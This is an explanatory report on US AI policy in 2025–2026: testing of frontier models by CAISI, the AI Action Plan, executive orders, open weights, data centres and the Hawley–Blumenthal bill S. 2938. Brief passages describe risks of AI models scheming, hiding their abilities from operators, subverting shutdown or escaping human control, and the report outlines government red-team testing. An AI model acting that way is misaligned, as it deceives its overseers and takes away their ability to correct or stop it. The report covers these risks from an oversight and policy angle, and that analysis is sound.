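# Frontier model safety, open-weight models and data centres in the 2025 AI policy talks between the White House and Congress

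## Who was negotiating over AI in 2025, and over what?

In 2025 the White House and the US Congress disputed three questions about AI. The first was whether the government should test the most capable models, and whether a company should need a satisfactory result before releasing one. The second was whether companies may publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The third was how fast companies may build data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, and who should pay for the power they use.

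The White House and Congress dealt with these questions over the year through presidential orders, committee hearings, bills and private bargaining between White House staff and congressional leaders, rather than in a single meeting. State AI laws were also in dispute throughout, because states had begun to pass their own and the administration wanted Congress to override them.

### Models, weights and compute

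The model behind a service such as ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer trains the model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines. They can also keep adjusting the weights to undo restrictions that the developer trained in.

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights on their own or their partners' servers, and customers send questions to the models over the internet. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators in May 2025 that his company had given a copy of its weights only to the US national laboratories. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its code and information about its training data. Politicians and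 executives used the two terms interchangeably throughout 2025. For example, Altman promised the Senate that OpenAI would release an "open source model" that summer, and in August the company released two open-weight models.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. That description is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers often use training compute instead, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is

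training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training text),

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to about 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. Several US rules and bills draw their line at that figure. Its attraction is that a developer can work it out before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Its weakness has the same root, since the number measures effort and only hints at danger.

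### What a president can do alone

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can redirect their work and change how they use their existing powers, but it cannot give them new powers or let them spend money that Congress has not authorised. The next president can cancel it immediately.

An executive order largely cannot override state law, which is known as preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, but Congress has to pass it. This gave Congress its leverage in 2025. The White House could drop Joe Biden's AI policies and speed up federal permits by itself, but it needed votes in both chambers to secure a lasting national rule for AI companies.

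Those votes were hard to find in the Senate. Senators may keep debating an ordinary bill until three-fifths of them vote to stop, so most bills need 60 votes out of 100. Republicans held 53 seats, which left them seven short. There were two ways to improve the odds:

- **Budget reconciliation.** The law limits Senate debate on this kind of budget bill to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it. In exchange, any senator may object to a provision that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or only an incidental one, and the provision then needs 60 votes to survive. A plain ban on state AI laws has no obvious place in a budget, which is why its Senate backers tied it to federal broadband money.
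- **A must-pass bill.** Congress enacts a defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), every year. It still needs 60 votes in the Senate, but few members want to be seen voting against the armed forces, and so party leaders try to attach unrelated measures to it. The committees that write the bill have reason to resist anything that might sink it.

The administration's allies tried both routes in 2025, and both failed.

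### The people and their powers

President Donald Trump could issue executive orders, sign or veto bills, and publicly pressure his own party. Three advisers did much of the daily work.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) described him as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley. His post was new and temporary. He was a special government employee, which normally limits a person to 130 days of work in a 12-month period, according to DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*. He ran no department, and his influence came from his access to the president and his part in writing policy.

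Michael Kratsios had a firmer institutional base as director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office. The Senate confirmed him by 74 votes to 25 on 25 March 2025. He came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Axios' *Michael Kratsios confirmed to lead OSTP* (2025) predicted that he would work closely with Sacks on regulation. The two co-authored the AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025. In December Trump assigned them to draft a federal standard for Congress to enact, as Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported.

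Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser for AI, had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence in government, says he helped draft both the Action Plan and the December order against state AI laws. Sacks moved to an outside advisory council early in 2026, and Krishnan left in June. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), influence had by then passed to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

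Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was the central figure in the Senate. As chairman of the Commerce Committee, he decided which bills it took up and who testified. He wanted light regulation and a limit on state laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted federal technical standards and public money for research. She could not set the agenda, but Republicans needed some Democratic votes to pass any bill that required 60.

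Not all Republicans backed Cruz. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had worked for years to protect children online and stop unauthorised digital copies of performers, and she feared that preemption would override state laws on both. Josh Hawley of Missouri was more hostile to large technology companies than most of his party. In September, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required government evaluation of advanced models before their release.

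House Republicans had a narrow majority and fewer procedural obstacles. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, controlled the floor schedule. He and Sacks led the autumn effort to put preemption into the defence bill, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Brett Guthrie of Kentucky chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of technology and energy law and wrote the first moratorium on state AI laws into the House budget bill. Jay Obernolte of California, who had led a bipartisan House task force on AI, was the party's main drafter of AI legislation. He planned a bill to write the Commerce Department's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), into law. Kratsios praised the centre's mission at a hearing in January 2026 but would not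 endorse writing it into law, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*.

### The position in January 2025

When Trump took office, the main federal rules for frontier developers came from Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which had to have at least tens of billions of weights, work across many kinds of task, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The Federal Register's text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model could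 meet the definition even if the finished product had safeguards.

Companies developing such models, or intending to, had to give the government information on:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them from attack;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

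Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, but real training runs use only part of the capacity and take longer.

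Biden's order could require private companies to report to the government because it relied on the Defense Production Act, an existing statute about securing industrial supplies for national defence. A company whose tests went badly had to tell the government, but the reporting provisions did not require it to wait for permission to release the model. Cruz nevertheless saw the order as the groundwork for audits and certification. The case for the order was only that officials cannot prepare for a dangerous capability they don't know about.

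Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains few operative instructions. Three officials, including the science adviser and Sacks as special adviser, had 180 days to produce an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI.

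The new order did not replace the reporting duties. It also did not mention open weights or data centres, and Biden's separate order on AI infrastructure, Executive Order 14141, stayed in force until Trump replaced it in July with Executive Order 14318. For the first half of 2025, the administration had removed the old policy on frontier models but not yet written its own. Policy later moved partly back towards oversight. Executive Order 14409, from 2026, contains some tasks similar to those in the Biden order that had set the reporting duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, though it does not introduce licensing.

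### The hearing of 8 May

All three disputes came up on 8 May 2025, when Cruz's committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The witnesses were Altman, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. All four ran companies that stood to gain from faster construction and lighter rules. No state official, independent researcher or consumer group testified. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

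On testing, Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). He had welcomed regulation before another Senate panel two years earlier. Smith also warned against pre-approval, including by states. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not. He said "some policy is good", but that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far.

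Most Democrats asked for something milder than Cruz had described. Cantwell wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to set AI standards. Su, Intrator and Smith each agreed. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Cruz answered that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. Todd Young, a fellow Republican, at least partly sided with Cantwell, suggesting that if the United States adopted no standards, other countries would write them without it. Smith agreed and pointed to privacy, where many American companies follow European law at home because Congress never passed a national law.

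John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders, and Altman called external testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had reintroduced a bill the day before to improve the government's own capacity to test. Ed Markey of Massachusetts came closest to proposing a mandatory check, with a bill that would make companies look for discrimination in their algorithms before deploying them, but it did not cover weapons or cyberattacks. The parties therefore differed less on frontier testing at that hearing than their language suggested, and the open question was whether anyone would make testing compulsory.

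Open models were less divisive, because senators discussed them mainly in terms of competition with China. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model, and its app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in downloads. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, worried that developers in poorer countries would build on free Chinese models. Altman answered that the United States should lead in both open and closed models. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, had bills to keep DeepSeek off government devices and stop federal contractors from using it.

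Smith's reply to Rosen distinguished DeepSeek's app from its model, which matters for any such ban. He said Microsoft did not let its employees use the app because of data going back to China and the propaganda in its output. But because the model was open, Microsoft could analyse it and change it to remove what Smith called "harmful side effects". Altman acknowledged a drawback of that openness later in the hearing, when Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. He said open-weight models were "a great thing on the whole", but he did not believe anyone could stop people generating such material. Nobody at the hearing proposed restricting the release of American weights.

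The most specific requests concerned data centres. Asked for five words on what the industry needed from government, Smith started with "More electricians", and Intrator wanted it to be easier to build large things. Intrator called the permitting process "excruciating". Smith said Microsoft could usually get its state and local permits in six to nine months, while the federal wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers took 18 to 24 months. Budd was working on a bill that would spare projects a drawn-out case-by-case review if they met published standards at the outset.

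Senators from both parties pressed on cost. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked how to shield other customers from the cost of serving data centres. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, cited a newspaper report that demand from data centres could raise household power bills by as much as 20 percent. Altman called for more power generation, which he hoped would lower prices for everyone. Smith described a 400-megawatt site in Wisconsin where Microsoft had asked the state regulator to charge it higher rates, so that neighbours would not pay for improvements to the grid. He said the company followed the same principle elsewhere, but this was its own policy and did not bind its competitors. Luján added that data centres strain water supplies and bring few long-term jobs.

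Senators disagreed about where the power should come from. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained that 90 percent of the generating capacity added the year before was wind and solar, which he considered expensive and unreliable. Markey put the share at 94 percent, counting batteries, and argued that this was a reason to keep the subsidies.

At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman was unsure what a learning period meant but said that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me", and the others broadly agreed. Smith wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews", so his support implicitly depended on it having such reviews.

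Two weeks later the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The table lists the year's main events.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| 23 January | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and calls for an AI action plan. |
| 8 May | The Senate Commerce Committee hears executives from OpenAI, AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft. |
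| 22 May | The House passes a budget reconciliation bill that includes a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. |
| 1 July | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the moratorium. |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, and Trump signs Executive Order 14318 on data-centre permits. |
| 29 September | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their bill on evaluating advanced AI. |
| 18 November | Trump publicly urges Congress to override state AI laws. |
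| 2 December | Scalise says the defence bill is not the best place for preemption. |
| 11 December | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. |

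## How did the government test frontier models without a law requiring it?

After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, no federal rule required AI developers to tell the government about new models or share their test results. Government scientists continued to test models because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let them. The Trump administration kept those agreements, renamed the office that ran them and focused it on national security. In 2026 the administration gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in testing for cyber risks. It also used export controls, not a testing agreement, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public.

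### How a voluntary evaluation works

The government tested frontier models through agreements with their developers. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small office inside NIST, signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. The Institute would get access to their new models before and after release, according to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Early access allows a developer to fix problems before outsiders can use the model. After release, testers can study the version that people actually use, with its safeguards in place.

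In one well-documented case, the US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024. They assessed its abilities in cyberattacks, biology research and writing software, including software that improves other AI models. They published no chemical tests of o1, but according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the partnership later covered chemical risks too.

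The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Staff ran trial tests on a small "development set" of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might hide what the model could do.
2. They adjusted their instructions and software to remove the faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They went back to the development set to deal with the remaining faults, then ran the full set again.
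5. They wrote up the results. OpenAI received the initial findings before it released the model.

The early copy of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. Without the repairs, the testers could have mistaken a formatting fault for an inability to hack.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes three test methods. Testers asked the model questions with known answers. They also gave it practical tasks on a virtual computer, where it issued a command, read the result and chose the next command until it succeeded or ran out of steps. In the third method, experts watched the model work. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped the US institute with the cyber tests, and those from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

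The US cyber test consisted of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge. If one success in ten counts as solving a challenge, o1 solved 45 percent of them, or 18, and the best comparison model solved 35 percent, or 14. The testers estimated their uncertainty by dividing the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of tasks minus one. For o1 that gives

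standard error ≈ √(0.45 × 0.55) ÷ √39 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two models. The pattern of successes tells a little more. The new model solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

In biology, o1 did about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice questions about research tasks, and better when it could use specialist software. The British institute did not publish its own biology findings. When the US institute asked it to improve other AI models, o1 achieved on average 48 percent of the best human improvement, against 49 percent for the best comparison model. On the British cyber tasks at "apprentice" level, NIST gives o1 a score of 36 percent, but the technical report gives 46 percent.

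These comparisons could show whether o1 added much to what the public could already use, but not whether it was safe. US AISI and UK AISI warned against treating the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". The testers had limited time and spent much less than paying people to do the same tasks would have cost, so the scores may understate what o1 could do. The copy they tested also lacked some of the safeguards in the public version.

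If testers find a problem, they tell the developer, who decides what to do. The agreement gives the government no power to delay the release. This arrangement can still work well. In 2025, government testers found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. But a quick fix was in OpenAI's interest, so the example is little evidence of how a developer would act in the harder case, where fixing the problem meant postponing a valuable product.

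### What changed on 3 June 2025

The AI Safety Institute was in a weak position at the start of the Trump administration. In February 2025, amid reports of firings, neither it nor NIST had a permanent head, according to Fortune (2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured what he called a "light-touch model", with voluntary standards like those the United States uses in cybersecurity.

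On 3 June he announced that the Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's duties, which the table compares with the Institute's earlier work.

| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
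| Subjects of tests | For o1: cyber, biology, and software and AI development | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign AI | A smaller part of the work | Assessing rivals' models, including for hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Co-hosting the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad |

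Lutnick presented this as a break with the past and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but the Institute's standards had been voluntary and had never legally limited anyone. Much of its testing work continued after the change. The clearest additions were studying foreign models and opposing foreign rules.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" favours dangers that a tester can already show in an experiment, such as a model breaking into a computer, over dangers that researchers expect from later models, such as a system escaping human control. The new list also omits AI that speeds up AI development, which the o1 tests had covered, although the words "such as" allow for it. A small office has good reason to start with what it can measure. But a risk may become demonstrable only once a model that poses it exists, which is late to start designing the test.

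CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation can conflict with its testing. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to support the kind of rule CAISI is supposed to resist. CAISI's staff would then have a reason to keep the finding quiet. This is a weakness in the design, though no public evidence shows that it has changed a result.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

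Seven weeks later, the AI Action Plan gave CAISI a larger role. Its section on frontier risks says the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, nuclear or other weapons. It recommends that CAISI evaluate such models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that have expertise in these weapons and attacks. CAISI and the security agencies would also build and update tests, and examine foreign models for security flaws.

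The Plan also asks federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. Without them, the government would depend on companies to explain what test results mean. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's tasks in 2026, described a large knowledge gap between industry and government. Companies keep much of what they know secret, and officials receive few briefings, most of them general.

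A separate part of the Plan proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI's help. It would study interpretability (how a model's internal calculations produce its answers), control (keeping a model from causing harm even if its developers cannot fully trust it) and robustness (withstanding inputs designed to make the model misbehave). The Plan also proposes hackathons in which outside researchers would test AI systems. The research is a sensible complement to evaluation, since testing a model's behaviour alone cannot explain why it behaved as it did.

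The Plan places no duty on developers and does not ask for a law that would make them submit a model for testing, report a large training run, wait for a result or publish one. Biden's order had at least required them to report their own safety tests. Even the agencies had no legal duty to act, because the Plan consists of recommendations. IFP remarked that the document is a "should" and not a "shall", and Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in it.

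NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements after CAISI's research and evaluations.

### Money, staff and legal footing

For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, so CAISI could receive less. The amount was the same in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brought its working budget to about $15 million.

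IFP estimated that CAISI needed $26 million a year for a minimal version of its tasks and $84 million for all of them. The United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its own institute as a share of total government spending. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for roughly 43 such employees if CAISI bought no computing power. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's estimate for the minimal version.

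Recruitment is difficult even with funding, because people who can test a frontier model can earn far more by building one. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader.

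CAISI has no statute of its own. It relies on NIST's general mission, set out in the U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence*, and on instructions from the commerce secretary. The secretary can rename the office and rewrite its duties by announcement, and so can also shrink it. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

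Congress made little progress in changing this in 2025. Luján's bill in May concerned the government's capacity to test in general. Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law was still in preparation in January 2026, and the House science committee approved it unanimously that June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, 2026), but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte thought CAISI would need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact figure.

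### The case for relying on consent, and its limits

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to its speed, since two parties can sign or change an agreement without waiting for Congress. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

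Cooperation also gives testers things that are hard to specify in a law. Developers often supply CAISI with a version of the model that has weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The government contributes secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack. A law could also require access, but a company that expects a penalty for a bad result has a reason to hand over only the minimum. This is a plausible argument for voluntary testing, though there was no American testing law to compare it with.

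The weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can refuse or leave. Until May 2026 the publicly announced agreements covered only two companies, and the Congressional Research Service noted that they did not provide for public information about the tests. The feared withdrawals had not happened by then. A spokesperson told Axios that the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), and more companies had joined. But there had been no public conflict under these agreements in which the government wanted to stop a launch and the developer wanted to proceed.

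The more immediate problem is that the results are private, so outsiders can't tell from a count of 40 evaluations how many found something serious or what the developers did about it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on biological or cyber capabilities could help an attacker. However, the government could withhold the dangerous details and still publish which models it had tested and whether it found a serious problem. Without that information, the public has to trust the government and the developers, who both benefit from appearing to have the matter under control.

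The disagreement is about what happens when safety and commercial interest conflict. If companies nearly always want to fix what testers find, voluntary testing provides most of the benefit with few drawbacks. But a voluntary scheme is least effective for the most important problems if fixing them means months of delay.

### Classified tests and the August framework

Kratsios still described testing as a matter of technical standards when he appeared before a House subcommittee in January 2026. He said NIST had a "very important role" in developing ways to measure models, according to IAPP, and he wanted regulators in each field, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical AI, to apply their own rules. When a Democrat said NIST had lost 400 staff the previous year, Kratsios said he was unfamiliar with the cuts. In July he told the House science committee that CAISI "can certainly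 benefit from more resources".

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. IFP judged the government "largely unprepared", even though cyber risk had been on CAISI's list of demonstrable risks from the start. The White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and CISA, which defends critical infrastructure, still lacked access to the model weeks after its release.

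On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Unlike the 10^26 threshold, this standard measures capability directly. But the test covers only cyber abilities, and the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, has only a consultative role.

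The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The NSA's role in testing is a problem because the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out. The paper proposed that federally funded research centres with security clearance assess the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An extra assessor would take time and money, but these centres do not depend on AI developers for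 income, and the government would still make the final decision.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocates urged Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), and CBS News (2026) reported the next day that it was still secret. Keeping test questions secret can be justified because developers could train a model to do well on them, but that does not justify withholding the scheme's rules, such as who may join as a trusted partner and what happens after a bad result.

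CAISI's own reports also became harder to obtain. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites unnamed Wall Street Journal sources who said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carried out the June order. Budd, the North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June. He supported a role for the NSA but argued that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses about flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). NIST later listed June and August publications on Chinese models, so the pause was not total, but the Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

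### Pressure without a testing law

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that explicitly did not require a licence or approval before release, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Altman called the change "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

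The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events made the scheme voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what might happen to one that resisted. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that no statute set the conditions, required an explanation or gave the company a clear route to court.

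In 2025 critics of voluntary testing worried mainly that developers could withdraw. By mid-2026 the government had shown that it could hold back a model, and developers had no published standard for when it might do so. A testing law would have imposed requirements on companies and could also have limited officials' discretion.

### The September Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on companies' promises about their own management. Trump signed it in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

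The Accord originally had no dates. In early December the White House published a timetable, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

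An outside auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules between model releases, which a short government test cannot do. But the companies hire the auditors, and the timetable sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work before a company has settled its rules.

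## Would Congress have made testing a condition of release?

On 29 September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have made voluntary testing mandatory. Under S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a company would have had to join a federal testing programme before releasing a frontier model, but the model would not have had to pass any test. A year later the bill had still not received a vote. By December 2026 other members of Congress had drafted three proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model.

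### What S. 2938 would have required

The bill covered any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution, which normally also needs the president's signature. This stopped officials from extending the bill to smaller developers on their own, but it also made the definition slow to update if the technology changed.

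The duties applied to anyone who designed, produced, owned or substantially modified such a system for commercial use. They began when a developer took steps to start a training run.

The Energy Department would have had 90 days to set up the testing programme. One reason for choosing it is that it runs the national laboratories, which according to Altman already held a copy of OpenAI's weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* also cited the department's national security research and supercomputers, but predicted that civil-liberties advocates and industry would both question the choice.

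Government testers would have tried to get past each model's safeguards, using teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, independent outsiders would have assessed the models too. Each developer would then have received a formal report on the risks. The main aim was to estimate how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defined to include:

- a loss of control, such as a model subverting an attempt to shut it down;
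- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group would turn the model into a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- "scheming", where a model deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

Testers can check whether a model hides an ability, but the last item does not suit a laboratory test because a model's effect on jobs depends on how many employers use it and for what. The definition of loss of control was also very loose. It included any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answered in English when asked for French would technically count. The department would have had to narrow both definitions before it could measure anything useful.

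The bill would have required developers to hand over whatever the secretary asked for and needed for the programme. This could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it and details of how the developer built it. The weights are the most sensitive, because a thief who copied them from a government computer could run the model. The bill had no clause on how the department should protect them.

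A developer that refused to participate or withheld materials could not legally deploy its model. "Deploy" meant giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing the weights. The fine for breaking either rule was at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. Over a year, the minimum would total $365 million, which Biometric Update said was high enough to stop even the largest companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. But that is less than 2 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales, so a court might have had to impose a larger fine to deter a developer of that size.

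The programme would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have had to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. The plan would have had to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically.

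The bill's most far-reaching clause would have required the department to develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if it seemed likely to arise. The bill defined superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Carrying out any of these options would have required action by Congress.

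### Taking part without passing

The bill contains no safety criteria that had to be met before deployment. A developer could deploy a model as long as it participated in the programme and supplied what the secretary requested. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* made the bill sound stricter by reporting that a developer could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria".

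A model could therefore have done badly on every test and still been released the next day. The Energy Department would have told the company about the danger and reported it to Congress, but the bill would not have let it stop the release. The department would have been in much the same position as CAISI under its voluntary agreements, except that developers could not have refused to take part.

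But the bill could also be read much more strictly. It did not define "participate" or set a time limit for testing. An official could have decided that a developer had not participated until the tests were finished, and a backlog would then have kept the model off the market. The bill gave companies no special route of appeal. It also set no separate start date for the ban, so a company that released a model in the first 90 days might have needed to join a programme that did not yet exist.

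Supporters of strong testing and opponents of licensing both had reason to want this clarified. A short amendment could have given the department, say, 30 days to test a model and stated what would happen when the time ran out.

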